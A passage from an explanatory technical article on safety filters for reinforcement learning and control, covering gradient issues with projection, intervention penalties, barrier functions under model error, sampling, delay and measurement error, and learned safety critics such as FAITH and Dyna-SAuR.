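An earlier remedy avoids the derivative of the projection. In 2021, Jyun-Li Lin, Wei Hung and colleagues proposed updates based on the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method. The algorithm takes the critic's slope at the current safe output and finds the point of the permitted set furthest in that direction. It then moves part of the way from the safe output towards that point and trains the network to propose the result. In the example where both pumps should run at 0.2, the slope at (0.5, 0.5) points towards (0, 0). Moving a tenth of the way gives the target (0.45, 0.45), so the policy is no longer stuck.

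### Policies that choose at random

Other algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws its proposal from a probability distribution. They don't need the critic's slope. They try different outputs and make those that turned out well more likely:

∇J = E[∇log π(w | x) A(x, u)].

The advantage A measures how much better the output was than the policy's average in that state. The other factor, the score, is the change in the weights that makes the sample more likely.

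Projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set, so the filtered outputs have no ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues prove that the score should instead be evaluated at the raw sample w, and the advantage at the output u that the filter sends. This follows from treating the filter as part of the environment, because w is then the policy's actual choice and the usual policy gradient formula applies to it.

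Evaluating the score at the projected output u instead of the sample w gives a wrong gradient. Suppose the cart policy from before draws accelerations with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, which are then clipped at 1. The score for the mean is (w − 0.8)/0.25. It averages 2.14 over the 34% of samples above the limit, but an algorithm that uses the clipped value gets only 0.8 for each of them. The correct scores average zero over all samples, so a reward that is the same for every output doesn't change the policy on average. With clipped outputs the scores average −0.46, so a constant reward of 1 would lower the mean.

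Yasuhiro Fujita and Shin-ichi Maeda refined the correct estimate in 2018 with the clipped-action policy gradient. All samples above the limit have the same effect, so the method replaces their individual scores with the average, here 2.14. This reduces the estimate's noise without changing its expected value.

According to Gros and colleagues, the correction also applies to predictive filters, which choose a whole plan, provided that the rest of the planning objective does not depend on the weights that training adjusts. If it does, the gradient requires more elaborate methods.

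Random sampling doesn't eliminate aliasing. If the cart's policy had a mean of 3, fewer than one sample in 10,000 would fall below the limit of 1. Nearly every trial would have the same output after projection, so the policy would learn almost nothing from comparing trials.

### Penalising interventions

Designers usually address aliasing by training the policy to propose safe outputs. They may want fewer interventions even when aliasing isn't a concern. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a robot's failsafe can brake abruptly or demand high torques, and that recovering from a full stop takes time.

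The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at every intervention, but Thumm and colleagues found that amount hard to tune. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the safety mechanism intervened. With 0.1, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance dropped drastically. They preferred to change the policy's proposed action before it could trigger the failsafe, either by projecting it or by drawing random replacements until one passed the check.

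A fixed penalty is also the same at (1, 1) and (3, 3), so it gives the policy no direction to move in. A proportional penalty, k‖w − u‖² with a weight k, grows with the size of the correction, so reducing it moves the policy's output towards the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work by Markgraf and Althoff in which policies with proportional penalties often outperformed policies with fixed ones or none. They also report that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025) confirmed this in experiments on quadrotor hardware.

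In principle, a proportional penalty leaves the best achievable value unchanged, since the policy can propose the best safe output and incur no penalty. A stochastic policy can't do this when that output is on the boundary, because some of its samples will always fall outside the safe set. Suppose the cart's reward equals the acceleration it sends, with a limit of 1 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. Without a penalty, the policy can raise its mean far above 1 and send almost exactly 1 every time. With k = 2, the best mean is 0.89, and the average acceleration sent is 0.74.

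A penalty in the reward doesn't help when the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient still has to pass through M. One alternative, the *per-sample loss*, adds k‖w − u‖² to the policy's training loss. This term acts on the proposal without going through the projection. If a policy proposes (1, 1) when both pumps should run at 0.2, the term pulls the proposal towards (0.5, 0.5), but the pull shrinks to zero at the boundary. The term also doesn't account for interventions at later steps.

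Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that learns the total future penalty of each proposal. The policy update subtracts this critic's gradient from the task gradient. In their single-state example, the per-sample loss moved the policy only to the boundary, while the penalty critic moved it into the interior.

### A comparison on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues then tested all these versions in simulation on four tasks. The first two were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In the third, a point robot had to find a short path to its goal past three obstacles, at least one of which was directly in the way. The fourth was to run a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the indoor temperature near a set point and always between 18 and 24 degrees.

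The experiments with deterministic policies used TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). They tested four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2, with seven training runs for each version and ten random seeds to evaluate every policy. The table gives the average returns with TD3, using the best weight for each method with a penalty or extra loss. Returns closer to zero are better. The last column compares training times without remedies.

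| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic | Time with filter in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 times |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 times |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 times |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 times |

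Without remedies, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged, which fits the prediction that exact zeros in the gradient do more harm than a nearly flat critic.

Both remedies improved the filter-in-policy version on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide and the best output can be well inside the permitted set. The simpler per-sample loss did better on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best outputs tend to be on the boundary. In the statistical tests by Markgraf and colleagues, at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat the penalty in the environment.

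The table favors the methods with a weight, since it shows the best of four attempts for each. Results also varied widely between runs. On the quadrotor, the standard deviation was above 10 for both the penalty and the penalty critic, so the gap of 1.5 between them is weak evidence of a real difference. A penalty can also hurt performance, as on the pendulum, where a weight of 2 with the filter in the environment lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building, every weight reduced both the interventions and the return. The per-sample loss was much less sensitive to the weight on the pendulum, where its return stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 for all four weights.

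For stochastic policies, Markgraf and colleagues used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which learns the same way under both arrangements. Its critic estimates only state values and computes the advantage from the rewards that follow. Both arrangements produce the same rewards and use the score of the raw sample, so their training updates are identical. The measured returns were also identical.

The effect of the remedies on A2C depended heavily on the task. On the pendulum, the return was −177 without any remedy, −25 with the best penalty and −7 with the best per-sample loss. On the quadrotor, penalties did better than the per-sample loss, with a return of −50 against −59. In the navigation task, A2C reached −19 without any remedy, better than every TD3 version, and every remedy made it worse. With a penalty weight of 2, the return fell to −56 and the average number of interventions rose from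 57 to 100. The policy may have stayed near an obstacle while the filter corrected it at every step, but Markgraf and colleagues don't establish the cause. They note that it is hard to weigh safety against performance in this task.

Training took 3 to 12 times as long with the filter in the policy as with it in the environment, mainly because the program has to differentiate through each projection. The measurements used cvxpylayers, so faster layers such as Πnet may narrow the gap. For now, it is sensible to start with the filter in the environment and move it into the policy only where the better returns justify the longer training.

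### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a sufficiently permissive filter can reach the same long-run performance as the best policy that never violates the safety limits. This result seems to contradict the losses described so far.

Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, meaning a safe one that is also least restrictive in the sense given earlier. It also assumes that training starts inside the largest control invariant set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. Three conclusions follow:

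1. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in the environment, provided its other requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best value in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

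The third conclusion rests on one equation. Let φ(x, w) be the output that the filter sends when the policy proposes w. Then

max over all w of Q(x, φ(x, w)) = max over safe u of Q(x, u).

The left side can't be larger, because φ returns only safe outputs. It can't be smaller, because the policy can produce the best safe output, which the filter passes unchanged. The equation holds in every state and for any estimate of Q, so the filtered problem and the original problem with hard limits have the same optimal value function.

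This argument holds even for filters that do not project. For example, a filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking also preserves the optimum.

The theorem and the earlier losses are compatible because they concern different policies. The pumps' proposal (1, 1) was optimal without the shared limit, but with the filter, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.6, 1.4) both do better. The theorem covers only policies that are optimal or nearly optimal with the filter present, and aliasing can keep training from finding one. The convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues cite apply to methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, not to deep networks like those that failed to converge in the comparison above. Oh and colleagues also leave open how fast learning converges under a filter.

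The assumption that the filter is perfect matters just as much. If a filter rejects some safe outputs, the same equation holds with the smaller set it accepts, so training can at best find the optimum within that set. With γ = 1, the cart's barrier filter brakes harder near the wall than safety requires, and training cannot recover the lost performance. The overly restrictive barrier in the lane-keeping comparison shows how large this loss can be.

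Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In one, a small car had to reach a goal between pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated a learned fallback manoeuvre for up to 100 steps and allowed a proposed action only if the car could stop safely. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. For comparison, they trained one policy by ending each run at the first violation and another with constrained policy optimisation.

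The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The neural estimate allowed some, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of both unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time driving into the wall. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig had reported similar gains in training efficiency.

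These experiments show that approximate filters can work well in practice, but they don't test the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The unfiltered policies are also a modest baseline, since nobody knows how close they came to the best safe policy.

### Safe but stuck

A policy designed without the filter can also come to a permanent halt. Suppose a robot moves in a plane with velocity u, its goal is the origin, and its policy is u = −x, which drives it straight there. A flat wall at x₁ = 3 stands in the way, and the robot starts on the far side, at (5, 1). A barrier filter with h = x₁ − 3 and γ = 1 requires

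u₁ ≥ −(x₁ − 3).

The filter slows the approach to the wall and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The robot travels in a straight line towards (3, 0) and stops there. At that point the policy still outputs (−3, 0), and the closest permitted velocity is zero.

If the wall has no end, (3, 0) is as close to the goal as the robot can get. If the wall ends two units to either side, the robot could go around it. The filter permits any motion along the wall, but the policy never outputs any.

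Whether a robot gets stuck at a curved obstacle depends on how flat the obstacle is. Let ρ be the radius of curvature of its surface at (3, 0). A robot on the surface, a small distance x₂ to one side, slides along it at the velocity

dx₂/dt = (3/ρ − 1) x₂.

At a round obstacle of radius 1, the robot's deviation from the axis grows and it slips past, unless it arrives exactly on the axis. If the obstacle's radius of curvature ρ at (3, 0) is larger than 3, the distance from there to the goal, the robot slides back to (3, 0) from either side. An ellipse centred at (2, 0), 2 units deep and 4 wide, has ρ = 4. Every robot that slides along its near side within about 1.5 of the axis gets stuck at (3, 0), although the goal is in the open behind the ellipse.

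In *Control Barrier Function-Based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2021), Matheus Reis, Pedro Aguiar and Paulo Tabuada analysed such rest points in controllers that combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, which is meant to bring the system to its goal. They showed that the combination can create additional rest points, particularly on the boundary of the unsafe set, and derived conditions under which these points attract nearby states. This can happen even for a linear system with a single convex obstacle, as with the ellipse. They extended the quadratic program to avoid unwanted rest points on the boundary.

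Changing the shape of the Lyapunov function can also keep the robot from getting stuck. The policy u = −x descends the function ½(x₁² + x₂²), whose level curves are circles, and the robot gets stuck where the obstacle is flatter than the circle that touches it. With ½(x₁² + ½x₂²), the policy becomes (−x₁, −½x₂). The sideways velocity at the ellipse is then (3/4 − 1/2)x₂, so a small deviation grows and the robot slides off. This doesn't work at a flat wall, because any pull towards the axis brings the robot back to (3, 0).

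There the policy itself has to output a sideways motion. If it outputs (−3, 1), the filter changes this to (0, 1), and the robot moves along the wall towards its end. Training with the filter in place can teach a policy to do this, since going round the wall yields more reward than standing still. But exactly on the axis, both ways round are equally good, so the critic's gradient along the wall is zero and a deterministic policy gets no learning signal from that state. Random exploration breaks the tie, and so does a planner that gives the robot an intermediate goal beyond the end of the wall.

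## When the model, the measurement or the timing is wrong

Every proof of permanent safety so far makes the same four assumptions. The model describes the real machine, or at least bounds how far the machine can deviate from it. The filter or governor has the correct current state. Its output takes effect when the proof assumes it does. The projection has a solution at every step, and the solver finds it in time.

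At p = 0.8 and velocity 0.6, full braking stops the cart at 0.98, which leaves a margin of 0.02. Any one of these small errors uses it up:

| Error | Where full braking stops the cart |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Wet rails weaken the brakes by a fifth | 1.025 |
| The position sensor reads 0.03 too low | 1.01 |
| The brakes respond 0.2 late | 1.10 |
| The solver fails and the cart coasts for one step of 0.1 | 1.04 |

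### Model error

A designer can treat most model errors as an unknown disturbance w, added to the predicted next state F(x, u), and assume that w always lies in some set W. A set K is *robust control invariant* if, from each of its states, some permitted output brings the next state into K under every disturbance in W. That output has to satisfy a tightened constraint: F(x, u) must be in

K ⊖ W = {z such that z + w is in K for every w in W}.

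This operation is called the Pontryagin difference, and Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues use it to tighten the limits of their reference governor. For example, subtracting [−0.1, 0.1] from [−1, 1] leaves [−0.9, 0.9].

Tightening an ordinary invariant set to allow for disturbances can leave the projection with no solution. Without disturbances, the unstable system from earlier, with next state 2x + u, can stay within |x| ≤ 1. If disturbances can shift the next state by up to 0.1, the tightened constraint requires a predicted state within |x| ≤ 0.9. From x = 1, the strongest allowed input, u = −1, gives a prediction of 1, so no input satisfies the constraint. The largest robust set is |x| ≤ 0.9. From x = 0.9, u = −1 gives a prediction of 0.8, and the worst disturbance brings the state back to 0.9.

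This set shrinks as the assumed disturbance grows. For a disturbance bound δ, the set is |x| ≤ 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.5 it is |x| ≤ 0.5. For any larger bound, no robust set exists, because a single disturbance can push the state further than the controller can bring it back.

For the cart, suppose wind can add up to δ to the acceleration in either direction. The brakes then provide a deceleration of only 1 − δ in the worst case, and a cart moving towards the wall is safe if

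p + v²/(2(1 − δ)) ≤ 1.

Without wind, 24% of the states with positions from 0 to 1 and velocities from 0 to 4 are safe. This share falls to 22% with δ = 0.1, 17% with δ = 0.5, and 7% with δ = 0.9. If the wind can be stronger than the motor, no state is safe, because the wind can push even a parked cart into the wall.

A small δ leaves the policy more room, but the guarantee fails if the real disturbance exceeds δ. For example, the state p = 0.8, v = 0.6 is just safe for δ = 0.1, but a steady wind of 0.15 would carry the cart past the limit to 1.012, even under full braking. The governors described earlier estimate the disturbance and cancel it, which makes a smaller δ valid, but the designer still needs a proven bound on the estimation error.

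### Decisions at intervals

A barrier filter can fail when the computer holds its output between decisions, as in the earlier example with a rate of 20. If decisions are 0.1 time units apart, a cart at velocity 1 moves a distance of 0.1 before the next decision.

A rate of 10 can be too high as well. At p = 0.7 and velocity 0.6, the stopping-distance barrier h is 0.12, so the bound is u ≤ −1 + 10 × 0.12/0.6 = 1, and the filter allows full acceleration. The barrier condition holds when the filter makes this decision but fails during the step. After a step of 0.1, the cart is at 0.765 with velocity 0.7, and full braking would stop it only at 1.01.

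Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin for what can happen between decisions. With steps of length T and the convention that h is non-negative on safe states, their least conservative condition of this kind is

dh/dt ≥ −(c/T) h + ½Tη,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and η bounds how fast dh/dt itself can fall during the step. The proof is short. At a time t into the step, h is at least h₀ + t(dh/dt) − ½ηt², where h₀ and dh/dt are the values at the start. Inserting the condition gives

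h(t) ≥ (1 − ct/T) h₀ + ½ηt(T − t),

and neither term can be negative before the step ends.

For the cart, dh/dt = −v(1 + u) falls fastest under full acceleration, at a rate of 2, so η = 2 and the margin is 0.1. With c = 1, the bound on acceleration at p = 0.7 becomes 0.83 instead of 1. After a step at this acceleration, full braking would stop the cart at 0.998.

But h is now only 0.0024, and no output satisfies the condition when h is below 0.01. The theorem holds only if a solution exists at every step, which it doesn't guarantee. In general, the filter has no valid output in the strip of the safe set where h is below ½ηT²/c, so halving the step T cuts the strip to a quarter. The older margins that Breeden and colleagues compare multiply the largest possible movement in a step by bounds on how fast the terms of the condition vary with the state. With those margins, the strip shrinks only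 in proportion to T. In two simulations, one of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and one of a spacecraft changing its orientation, the new conditions let the system complete its task in cases where an older one did not.

Some methods avoid the derivative. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) limits how far h can fall from its present value to its predicted value at the next decision, again with a margin for dips in between. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts minor violations instead. It proves that if the error from holding the output is small enough, the state stays in a slightly enlarged set, and faster sampling keeps that error small. A designer using this result has to set the original limit slightly inside the true safety boundary.

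### Delay

With a delay of 0.2, a cart at velocity 0.6 coasts 0.12 before the brakes respond, so the filter has to command braking at p = 0.70 rather than at 0.82. If the filter had already sent full acceleration for the last 0.2, those commands would still take effect first. The cart would cover 0.14, reach velocity 0.8 and need another 0.32 to stop. The stopping distance therefore depends on both the current state and the commands that have been sent but not yet carried out.

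Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, solve this with a prediction. For a delay τ, the filter stores the outputs of the last τ and uses them to compute the state x_p that the system will reach when the next output takes effect. The barrier condition then applies to this predicted state:

∇h(x_p)·f(x_p) + ∇h(x_p)·G(x_p)u ≥ −α(h(x_p)).

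The predicted state responds to u at once, so the ordinary theorem applies to it, and the real system passes through the same states τ later. The filter can't change outputs sent before it was switched on, so the proof has to assume that those outputs keep the system safe for a time τ afterward.

Molnar and colleagues simulated a car following another with a response delay of 1 second, the upper end of the 0.5 to 1 second they give as the usual powertrain delay of passenger cars. The safe set required the speed, in metres per second, to be at most twice the gap in metres. Without prediction, the following car left the safe set even when the car ahead drove at constant speed. With a prediction that assumed the car ahead would keep a constant speed, it stayed in the safe set until the car ahead braked.

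The third version also allowed for the car ahead braking at up to 2.5 m/s². Over one second, this can make the prediction wrong by 2.5 m/s in speed and 1.25 m in position. With margins for these errors, the following car stayed in the safe set. The car ahead braked at 2 m/s², within the assumed bound, so the following car kept slightly more distance than necessary.

A designer could also skip the prediction and treat the whole effect of the delay as a disturbance. In *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022), an automated truck controller that used prediction performed better than both one that treated the delay as a disturbance and one that ignored it.

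The delay may be uncertain, and late corrections tend to be larger, which makes actuator limits more important. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by treating the output as part of the state and filtering its rate of change. One constraint keeps the state safe and another keeps the output within the actuator's range. Sometimes no rate of change satisfies both constraints, even though each can be satisfied alone. Near the wall, for instance, the first might require the cart's acceleration to fall at a rate of at least 2 while the second allows a rate of at most 1.

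This conflict can arise only where the two constraints push the output in opposite directions, and Kiss and colleagues derive an exact test for it. The designer still has to check that every relevant state passes the test. They model an error in the assumed delay as a bounded disturbance and add a margin to their condition that is largest near the edge of the safe set.

### Wrong measurements

If the measured state is wrong, a filter projects onto the wrong set. For example, if the position sensor always reads 0.05 too low, a barrier filter that keeps the measured position below 1 can let the cart's true position approach 1.05, even though each projection is correct for the measured state.

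Molnar and colleagues also ran the car-following simulation without delay, but with the position of the car ahead overestimated by 1 m and its speed by 1 m/s. The following car left the safe set. It stayed inside when the filter allowed for errors of up to 1.4 in both.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives a general form of this repair. Suppose the true state is within a distance ε of the estimate x̂. The filter evaluates the barrier condition at x̂ and subtracts the most that the error could change it:

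dh/dt(x̂, u) − (a + b‖u‖)ε ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constant a bounds how fast ∇h·f and α(h) together change with the state, and b does the same for ∇h·G. The ‖u‖ term is needed because an error in the state also makes the effect of the output uncertain. This term turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex.

General constants can make the condition much too strict. For the cart with α(h) = h and velocities up to 1, a is 2.41 and b is 1. If the estimated state is p = 0.8 and v = 0.6 and the error bound is 0.01, the condition subtracts 0.034 under full braking. Since h is only 0.02, no output passes. Yet full braking is safe from every state within 0.01 of the estimate, because h is at least 0.008 at all of them. Molnar and colleagues note that a tighter, problem-specific bound gives the same guarantee.

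In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combine the measurement-robust barrier condition with backup policies, so the invariant set doesn't need a formula. They tested the method on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) develops a learned version for avoiding obstacles.

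Finding ε is the difficult part. If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, its error can be much larger for images unlike its training data. The 2020 paper bounds the worst-case error based on how densely the data cover the possible situations. Such a bound is of little use for situations with no data nearby.

An estimator that combines measurements over time can have an error bound that shrinks. In the governor by Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues, a weighted square V of the error satisfies

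V(k + 1) ≤ μV(k) + ρ,

where μ is below 1 and ρ accounts for the changing disturbance. With μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, an initial bound of 0.16 falls to 0.09, 0.055 and 0.0375, and approaches 0.02. The governor can therefore start with tight limits and relax them as the estimate improves, so the set of safe references grows over time.

### Deliberately perturbed observations

Somebody may also tamper with what a policy observes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that the optimal policies for many safe reinforcement learning problems become unsafe when an adversary carefully perturbs their observations. Perturbations designed for ordinary reinforcement learning didn't always have this effect. One kind of perturbation that did also increased the policy's reward, so safety violations need to be monitored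 separately because an operator who watches only the reward may miss them.

Liu and colleagues propose a robust training framework as a defence and evaluate it in experiments. It makes the policy itself less vulnerable to perturbations, but doesn't guarantee that none will succeed.

A filter's guarantee holds for every proposal, including one from a policy that an adversary has misled, as long as the filter gets the correct state, so it helps to give the filter its own protected sensors. If the filter shares the policy's sensors, a measurement-robust barrier still covers any perturbation that keeps the state estimate within ε of the true state, because its condition allows for the worst error of that size. The guarantee no longer holds if a perturbation pushes the estimate's error above ε.

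### Learning the safe set

For a system with dozens of state variables, designers often have neither a reliable model nor a formula for an invariant set. They can instead train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how dangerous each output is. Let the harm H(x) be positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones, the opposite sign from a barrier function. For the cart, H = p − 1. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the highest harm that will occur after output u if the controller keeps that maximum as low as possible from then on.

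An output is acceptable if Q ≤ 0. At p = 0.8 and velocity 0.6, full braking is acceptable because the cart peaks at 0.98, which gives Q = −0.02. A step of 0.1 at full acceleration gives Q = 0.11, so it is not acceptable.

The exact values satisfy

Q(x, u) = max(H(x), min over u′ of Q(x′, u′)),

where x′ is the next state. In words, the worst harm is either the present harm or the worst that will follow under the best continuation. Training applies this equation to recorded steps, without a model. A second network, the backup actor, learns the output with the lowest Q, which saves searching for the minimum.

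The usual training target includes a discount γ slightly below 1:

(1 − γ)H(x) + γ max(H(x), min over u′ of Q(x′, u′)).

Discounting makes learning more stable but changes the value being learned. Suppose the harm will be −0.2 for 20 steps and then unavoidably reach 0.02. The true value is 0.02, so the state is unsafe. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.02, so even a perfectly trained critic would accept the state.

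Real critics also have approximation errors, particularly where data are scarce. An overly cautious estimate reduces performance, but a single overly permissive one can let the system enter a state with no safe continuation. A safety argument that relies on each safe state leading to another then no longer holds. A hard guarantee therefore requires a bound on the error in every state the system can visit, not just a low average error.

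### FAITH

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a safety critic to train the filter as well. Projecting onto the set where Q ≤ 0 would require a nonlinear search at every step, so they train a network to output the correction directly. Given the proposal w, it produces an output u with a low value of

‖u − w‖² + λ max(0, Q(x, u) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and the weight λ rises during training. In operation, the filter only needs to evaluate the network once per step.

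The weight λ has to be large enough for the minimum to be at the true projection. For the cart in our state, with w = 1, δ = 0 and an exact critic, that projection is −0.65, and λ must be at least about 56. With λ = 25, the minimum is at an acceleration of 0.17, and after one step at that acceleration the cart can't stop before 1.05.

Unlike a projection, the formula gives an answer even when no output passes the critic. It then gives more weight to outputs with lower predicted peak harm. The exact minimiser's Q exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two permitted outputs. For the cart, D is 2, so λ = 1,000 keeps the predicted peak within 0.004 of the lowest possible. The trained network only approximates this minimiser.

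The policy that proposes w learns only from the task reward, with the filter treated as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a cart with the same dynamics as ours, which had to stay between −1 and 1 although the reward was highest at −2 and 2. From starting states where the cart could stay safe, FAITH had no violations in 4,096 test episodes for any of its three training runs. Its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the analytical optimum. From the 350 sampled starting states where a violation was unavoidable, its mean peak harm was 0.150, equal to the optimum.

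Reducing the final weight λ to a quarter lowered the safety rate to 0.01%. The filter also needed data from the backup actor's own runs. Without that data, the safety rate averaged 84% and varied widely between training runs.

The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a protected area. The area represented a nearby person, so falling over didn't count as unsafe. The robot walked in both tasks, and in the second it was also pushed at the start. The main baseline was the kind of simplified-model barrier filter described earlier, and the table shows two settings of its rate α.

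| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified-model barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simplified-model barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

A safety rate of 99.95% over 4,096 walks means two violations. FAITH was as safe as the most cautious barrier and had a clearly higher return. After a push, FAITH's safety rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than that barrier's, a difference small enough to be chance. Its return was lower because the robot often let itself fall away from the person instead of keeping its balance. In the runs where every method failed, FAITH's deepest intrusion into the protected area averaged 0.153, compared with 0.253 without a filter and at least 0.165 for the barriers.

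Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real G1, but they reported no violation counts or measurements of how sensor noise and delay affected it. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the finite λ and the learning errors.

### Dyna-style safety augmentation

FAITH collects unsafe experience during training, which is acceptable in a simulator. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), is designed to avoid failures while the policy is still learning. It trains the filter inside a learned model of the machine. The model consists of seven networks, and the method treats it as unreliable where their predictions disagree.

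The filter receives a reward of 1 for every simulated step that is safe and within the reliable region. Leaving that region ends the run with a penalty of 100, as a failure does. The policy then acts in the real environment through the filter. The new data enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

At each step the filter network outputs a vector z, of length between 0 and 1, that defines a half-space of permitted outputs. A projection then moves the proposed output into that half-space. The permitted outputs lie in the direction of z, and a longer z permits fewer of them. For a cart, z = −0.9 permits only accelerations of −0.8 or below. Every such half-space contains some outputs within the actuator's range, so the projection always has a solution. Whether that solution is safe depends on what the network has learned.

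Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with ten training runs each. In CartPole, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal at 4.1 without passing the end of the track at 4.8 or letting the pole tip more than 0.42 radians. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables had to walk without falling or jumping too high. They compared the method with three baselines. PPO-Lagrangian limits expected violations, DH-RL learns a similar filter by interacting with a simulator, and Infoprop-Dyna learns a model but has no safety mechanism.

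Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per training run on CartPole, and at least a hundred times fewer failures than any baseline on both CartPole and Walker. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on CartPole and matched PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

These counts leave out the initial 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The baselines also got that many uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair. But the method doesn't make learning safe from the first step, and anyone using it on a real machine would need existing logs or a safe way to collect data.

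Eisele and colleagues checked the predictions of five learned CartPole models on two slices of the state space. All predictions in the reliable region were accurate to within 0.01 per step. This supports the idea behind the method but doesn't prove it for every state. The filter also optimises over an average horizon of 100 steps, while an episode can last 500.

### When the projection has no solution

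Sometimes the projection finds no output because no safe one exists. In other cases a safe output exists, but the condition is too strict or the solver fails. At h = 0.0024, no output satisfied the sampled-data barrier condition, although full braking would still have stopped the cart in time. A fallback such as full braking can preserve the guarantee in such cases.

**Softened constraints** let the filter violate the condition. The filter minimises the change to the proposal plus a large penalty on the violation, as FAITH does. This always gives an output, but it doesn't guarantee that the state stays safe. The recovery mechanism by Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantees that the state returns to the safe region, but not that it never leaves.

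A backup controller preserves the guarantee if the designer or the filter has already verified that controller from the current state. It can follow the rest of a stored plan or, in a reference governor, hold the last safe reference. Yun and colleagues build this fallback into the projection with a backup barrier.

The verification has to account for the errors described above. For example, a full-braking manoeuvre verified for dry rails lets the cart reach 1.025 on wet ones. The backup controller must also be safe at the rate the computer will run it. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore defines the invariant set using one that updates its output only at the sampling times.

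Stopping is also a backup controller, and it needs the same check. It works for the cart if the cart stops before the wall, and for the leaking tank because closing the inlet makes the level fall. It doesn't work for a drone in flight, which falls when its motors stop, or for the unstable system, whose state moves away from zero when the output is zero.

| Response | Does it preserve permanent safety? |
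|---|---|
| Softened constraint | No, though some versions guarantee a return to the safe region |
| Remainder of a stored plan | Yes, if the system is still where the plan predicted and a safe terminal controller takes over |
| Verified backup controller | Yes, from the states that the verification covers |
| Last safe reference, held constant | Yes, if the tracking loop is stable and the prediction is valid |
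| Stopping | Only if the system stays safe while it stops and can then rest there |
| Learned backup without verification | No |
| Previous output, repeated | No |
| Policy's proposal, passed unchanged | No |
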